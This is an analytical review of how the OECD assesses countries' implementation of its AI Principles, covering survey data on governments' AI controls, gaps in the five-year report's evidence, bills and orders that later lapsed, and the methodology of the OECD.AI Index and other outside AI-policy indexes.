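While designing the Toolkit, the OECD held 14 interviews with government officials and development agency staff in January and February 2026. Participants across regions found it harder to put a strategy into practice than to write one, particularly when technical, legal and budgetary capacity was limited. Adherents had described similar difficulties in 2023. Officials in advanced economies wanted details of how other countries enforce and evaluate their policies, while those in emerging economies more often wanted help finding gaps and deciding where to start. The sample was small, 11 of the 14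 participants were from Asia-Pacific or Latin America and the Caribbean, and the OECD was asking about a tool meant to help with implementation.

The OECD's *Digital Government Outlook 2026* (2026), which covers how governments use digital technology, provides broader evidence. Its data come from a survey of 36 OECD countries, not including Germany and the United States, about policies in place in 2023 and 2024. The table shows some of the results on AI from one of the report's chapters, *Adopting and governing AI in government* (2026).

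| What governments had for their own use of AI | Countries (of 36) |
|---|---|
| A strategy for AI in government | 33 |
| Training programmes | 32 |
| An institution responsible for governing AI in the public sector | 30 |
| Required risk assessments before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| A formal transparency standard | 11 |
| Any study of the impact of an AI system | 10 |
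| An open register of algorithms | 6 |

Almost every country had a strategy, but each of the controls in the lower part of the table existed in fewer than half of them. Yet 35 of the 36 were already using AI somewhere in government. These figures cover only the public sector, where governments have the most direct control, so they don't measure how well companies follow the principles. Some governments may have added missing controls since, because many said they were developing them, partly to comply with the EU AI Act. The survey period also ended before the OECD released the Guidance and the Toolkit, so the results can't show whether either has helped.

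Digital government as a whole has a similar but less stark pattern. In *Digital governments at a turning point* (2026), another chapter of the Outlook, countries' average scores for 2025 were 0.87 out of 1 for strategy, 0.78 for implementation and 0.65 for monitoring. The OECD concludes that the gap between design and delivery "has not materially closed" since 2023, but the difference between its average scores for strategy and implementation halved, from 0.18 to 0.09. The average for monitoring also rose, from 0.45 to 0.65, though monitoring barely changed in some areas, including governments' use of data.

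Governments remain particularly weak at evaluating AI. Half of the countries said they based decisions to adopt AI on evidence of potential efficiency gains or cost savings, but only 28% had studied the impact of at least one AI system in government. The OECD questions what evidence the others were using, and is preparing a practical guide to measuring this impact.

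## How strong is the evidence that countries follow the principles?

In its five-year report, the OECD reached the same conclusion for all ten principles: "Evidence indicates progress by Adherents". It listed examples of national policies under each principle but gave totals for only four. It counted over 300 initiatives for inclusive growth (1.1), and the totals for research, data and computing, and skills are given earlier. It gave no totals for fairness, transparency, safety, accountability, regulation or international co-operation.

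The OECD mostly lacks a baseline for measuring progress. It could compare national strategies with 2017, when only a few countries had one, but it gave no 2019 level for any principle. The database started in 2020, so its growth partly reflects governments reporting policies they already had.

The OECD also did not define what would have counted as a lack of progress. With 46 adherents and 850 initiatives to choose from, it could probably have found a few good examples for any principle even if most governments had done nothing. Some of the examples it chose are weak evidence. The 2019 Recommendation called on those who build or run AI systems to keep their data, processes and decisions traceable. As evidence on record-keeping for traceability, the OECD cited a data dictionary that Türkiye was still preparing and a US presidential memorandum on access to federal data. Both concern government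 data, and neither shows that anyone can trace how a deployed AI system reached a decision.

### What a count of policies can't show

The database records that Canada has a rule on impact assessments for automated decisions, but a count of entries does not show whether institutions comply with that rule or whether the assessments prevent harm. Checking compliance would require comparing the published assessments with the systems in use. Measuring harm prevention would be harder still, since it would mean looking for systems that officials changed or dropped because of the assessments. As noted earlier, OECD staff check entries but do not vet them for effectiveness.

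The gap is wider for the five values-based principles, which depend mostly on what companies do. Under human-centred values (1.2), the OECD described the government measures as "primarily non-binding", and a guideline would count as an initiative even if no company had read it.

The OECD has one source on harm from AI systems, its AI Incidents Monitor, which collects reports of incidents from international media. The five-year report describes the monitor as a "reality check" on the OECD's definition of an incident and its planned reporting framework. The OECD did not use it to check the verdicts on the principles. Doing so would have provided evidence about AI systems rather than about policy documents, though the evidence would have been imperfect, because many incidents never become public and a rise in reports may only mean that journalists are paying more attention.

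Even if a policy works, the OECD principles may not have prompted it. Several of the examples are older than the principles. Under transparency (1.3), the report cites a French law of 2016 and the EU's data protection regulation, which took effect in May 2018. Canada's rule on automated decisions took effect on 1 April 2019, seven weeks before the Council adopted the Recommendation. These measures are consistent with the principles, but the principles can't have caused them. Existing policies may instead have shaped the principles, since governments that already had such policies helped to write the text.

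Estimating the effect of adherence would require knowing what the same governments would have done without it, but the database allows only a crude comparison between adherents and other jurisdictions. If all 46 adherents and the EU reported something, they averaged about 18 initiatives each by January 2024, while the other 23 jurisdictions averaged about seven. However, most adherents are rich countries with big administrations and long-standing ties to the OECD, so they would probably have had more AI policies, and reported more of them, even without accepting the Recommendation.

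Documents that name the OECD are better evidence of influence. One example is the EU's AI Act, which copied the OECD's definition of an AI system. The five-year report includes others. Denmark and Ireland put the principles into guidelines for their public sectors, and Mexico referred to them in recommendations on personal data. Often, though, documents refer to the OECD alongside other sources. The Canadian government's companion document to its AI bill described the bill as in line with the OECD principles, the proposed EU AI Act and the American NIST framework, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

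The governments being assessed supply most of the evidence, and their delegates approve the report, so nobody involved has much reason to look for failures. The process can still produce criticism, as the remarks on jobs and computing needs show.

### What became of the measures cited

The five-year report cites Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) under four principles, as an example of legislation to protect democratic values (1.2), of transparency requirements (1.3), of a duty to document how systems work (1.5) and of a general AI law (2.3). The OECD correctly called it a proposal each time, but all four examples are the same bill, and it never became law. It died in January 2025, when the prime minister had Parliament prorogued, which ends all unfinished government bills.

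AIDA was part of a larger bill, C-27, which would also have created a Consumer Privacy Protection Act. Neither part took effect. The OECD cited the privacy act under transparency, as it had AIDA, but this time didn't mention that the act was only proposed.

| Measure | Cited under | Status in April 2024 | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (Canada) | 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2.3 | Bill | Died in January 2025 |
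| Consumer Privacy Protection Act (Canada) | 1.3 | Part of the same bill | Died in January 2025 |
| Executive order on AI (United States, 2023) | 2.3, 2.4 | In force | President Trump revoked it in January 2025 |
| AI Act (European Union) | 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 2.3, 2.4 | Last stages of adoption | The EU adopted it in June 2024 |
| Convention on AI (Council of Europe) | 1.2, 2.3 | Text final, not yet adopted | Opened for signature in September 2024 |

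The American order mattered most under skills and jobs (2.4), where the OECD cited it both as an example of involving workers and as one of only three examples of monitoring AI's effect on employment. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, nine months after the report, though some of the agencies' work under it may have continued.

This doesn't make the report wrong about April 2024, and some proposals, such as the EU AI Act, did become law. But the report draws the same conclusion from bills, orders that the next president can cancel and binding statutes, so readers have to look up each measure to find out how secure the progress was.

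### How many governments answered the questionnaire

The five-year report's other main source was the December 2023 questionnaire, but it is unclear whom its answers represent. The OECD wrote that "most Adherents" saw benefits from joining and that most saw disinformation and threats to cybersecurity as the main risks of advanced AI. It did not give an overall response rate.

The only numbers are in the notes to two charts, which show that 17 respondents (37% of the 46 adherents) answered the question on the opportunities of generative AI and seven (15%) answered the one on its risks. In the passages on these questions, "most Adherents" can therefore only mean most of those that replied. That could be as few as nine governments for opportunities, about a fifth of all adherents, and four for risks.

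"Seven" could be a slip for "seventeen", since the wording of the two notes is otherwise almost identical. Or the OECD may have copied the note from its earlier work for the G7, whose questionnaire contained the same questions and went to seven countries. It is also possible that other questions received more answers than these two.

If roughly 17 adherents replied to the questionnaire overall, the views of more than half are missing. Governments that use the principles a lot were probably more likely to reply, which would make the answers too favourable. The delegates who received the questionnaire also belong to the working party that prepared the report. Their answers about difficulties are more convincing than those about benefits, because delegates have little to gain by admitting that their government lacks technical knowledge or money.

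The OECD also concludes more about publicity than the adherents' answers support. Its conclusions describe the principles as "widely disseminated", but while several adherents described steps to make them known at home, others gave no examples. The OECD itself took the lack of examples as a sign that "more efforts may be needed".

The OECD can get better response rates, as it did in its 2024 survey of EU member states.

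### Should the OECD grade governments at all?

There is a reasonable case for describing countries' policies rather than grading them. The principles are voluntary and leave most choices to governments, so there is no agreed threshold for compliance. The 2021 and 2023 reports were meant to help officials learn from one another, and a good description of Norway's sandbox helps them more than a score for Norway would. Officials who expect to be graded may also be less open about what went wrong.

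Many governments seem to share this view. While designing its AI Policy Toolkit, the OECD heard consistently in workshops and interviews that governments wanted guidance without strict compliance or a ranking against a single standard. It organised the Toolkit's questionnaire by policy area rather than by principle, partly to signal that the Toolkit was not a compliance audit, and avoided numerical answer scales, which might have looked like scoring. The OECD says a government's answers stay private unless its officials share them. That should encourage honest answers, but it also means the Toolkit will produce little public evidence on implementation.

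In the same research, policymakers told the OECD that they generally found it straightforward to map their national plans to the principles. This weakens the case for the current reports, because if almost any AI plan fits the principles easily, a plan that fits is not much evidence that the government is following them.

Grading countries has risks too. If an index counts strategies and institutes, a government can raise its score by publishing a strategy or setting up a showcase institute, which is much faster than retraining workers. A single set of criteria may also suit rich countries better than poor ones.

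But the OECD has options besides case studies and a league table. Some adherents asked for benchmarking in the 2023 questionnaire, and for public procurement the OECD reports the percentage of adherents that follow a given practice, which needs no ranking. The OECD also scores its members' digital government, and their average rose from 0.61 in 2023 to 0.70 in 2025, according to Digital Watch's *OECD says governments need stronger delivery capacity for digital transformation*. Since members already accept those scores, the objection to scoring AI policy can't be that they reject all scoring.

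### The OECD.AI Index

The OECD has since built a scored measure for AI as well, the OECD.AI Index, and published its technical paper on 19 February (OECD, 2026). A group of outside experts and government delegates had met eight times over two years to work on it, and the secretariat presented it to the working party five times.

The Index has five components, one for each of the recommendations to governments (2.1 to 2.5). Each component has sub-components for the parts of the recommendation that the OECD can measure, and each sub-component has one or more indicators. There are 28 indicators in total, fewer than six per component on average. In the technical paper, the OECD (2026) lists the steps that turn them into scores:

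1. **Harmonisation** makes data from different sources comparable.
2. **Imputation** fills in missing values with estimates.
3. **Normalisation** puts all the indicators on a common scale, so that money can be combined with, say, a number of policies.
4. **Weighting** decides how much each indicator counts.
5. **Aggregation** combines the results into scores.

Each step involves choices that can change a country's position. A common way to normalise, for example, is to calculate (value − lowest value) / (highest value − lowest value). If a country spends 0.2% of its income on something, and the range across all countries is 0.1% to 0.5%, its score is 0.25. If the top spender then goes up to 0.9%, the country's score falls to about 0.13, even though its own spending is the same. A score calculated this way measures a country's position relative to others, not how fully its government has carried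 out a recommendation.

Weights matter just as much. If one country scores 0.9 for research and 0.3 for skills, and another scores 0.6 for both, they tie when the two areas count equally. When research counts double, the first country leads by 0.7 to 0.6. Imputation is another problem, because the score of a country with poor statistics rests partly on estimates.

The OECD calculated results for 2023 and 2024 and tested how robust and sensitive they were. The results differ greatly between countries and between components, according to the National Repository of Academic Texts' *ОЕСР* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of the paper. The ten nearly identical verdicts in the five-year report could not show such differences.

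The OECD explains on its website that its *AI Index* supports monitoring of the Recommendation but is neither a country ranking nor "an absolute measure of implementation". It plans to update the Index yearly and advises caution in comparing years, because the indicators and data may change. The Index is therefore better at showing where a country is weak compared with others than at showing whether it has made progress since joining.

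It is also not entirely clear whether the Index measures policies or their results. The website describes the Index as focusing on policies, institutions and other matters relevant to the Recommendation. In the Toolkit's FAQ, however, the OECD says that the Toolkit covers the actions governments have taken, while the Index measures what those actions produce, such as AI investment and research output. A composite can include both, but the distinction matters to anyone using the scores, because a country's private AI investment may be high due to its universities or capital markets, with little help from AI policy.

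The Index's largest omission is the five values-based principles. An earlier project page, also titled the OECD's *AI Index*, described a broader framework that would use all ten principles, capture trust and environmental impacts, and inform the 2024 review. The Index came out almost two years after that review and covers only the half of the Recommendation addressed to governments. The OECD has left room to add indicators, but the missing half will probably be harder to measure, because comparable figures are much easier to find on research than on whether companies' systems are fair or their explanations useful.

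The Index also covers only OECD members, so it does not yet include adherents such as Brazil, Egypt and Singapore. The OECD intends to add them as comparable data become available.

### Measurements from outside the OECD

The Portulans Institute's *The state of the art of existing AI indexes* (2025) compares how the main AI indexes, including those of Oxford Insights, Stanford University and the International Monetary Fund, choose, group and weight their indicators. Several of these indexes measure how ready a country is for AI or how strong its AI sector is, and a country could do well on both while ignoring the values-based principles. Two other indexes come closer to measuring implementation.

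The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American non-profit organisation, has rated countries' AI policies since 2020. Its index scores endorsement of the OECD AI Principles and their implementation as two separate questions, each worth a full point for "yes", half a point for "partly" and nothing for "no". The separation is useful because every OECD member automatically gets the point for endorsement. But a government can earn as much for endorsing the principles as for implementing them. The implementation score also rests on a single answer covering ten principles, which leaves a lot to the rater's judgement.

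The edition of CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* covering 2023 rated 80 countries and reports contributions from more than 500 experts in almost 90 countries. These contributors can find policies that a government didn't report, but it is hard to get hundreds of people to apply "partly" in the same way. CAIDP also changed its metrics for that edition to cover UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics in more detail and to include a resolution on generative AI by data protection authorities. A change in a country's score between editions may therefore reflect new criteria.

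Countries also earn credit in the index for diplomacy. CAIDP values Japan's steady role in making international rules at the OECD, the G7 and elsewhere, according to Herald Business, a Korean newspaper. Japan's own 2025 AI law has no strong penalties and does not prescribe how companies must comply. Rewarding international work is fair under principle 2.5, but such work is weak evidence of how people in Japan experience AI systems.

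The Global Index on Responsible AI, run by the Global Center on AI Governance in South Africa, comes closer to testing whether governments act on their policies. Its researchers look for a government framework on a given topic and, separately, for signs that the government has acted on it. The OECD's count of initiatives doesn't make this distinction, so a guideline that officials ignore adds as much to the total as one they enforce.

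Where researchers find a framework but no sign of action, the government may have done nothing, or it may have acted without leaving public evidence. The second explanation is more likely if the government publishes little. Even a sign of action is limited evidence, since an agency can start enforcing a rule without reducing any harm.
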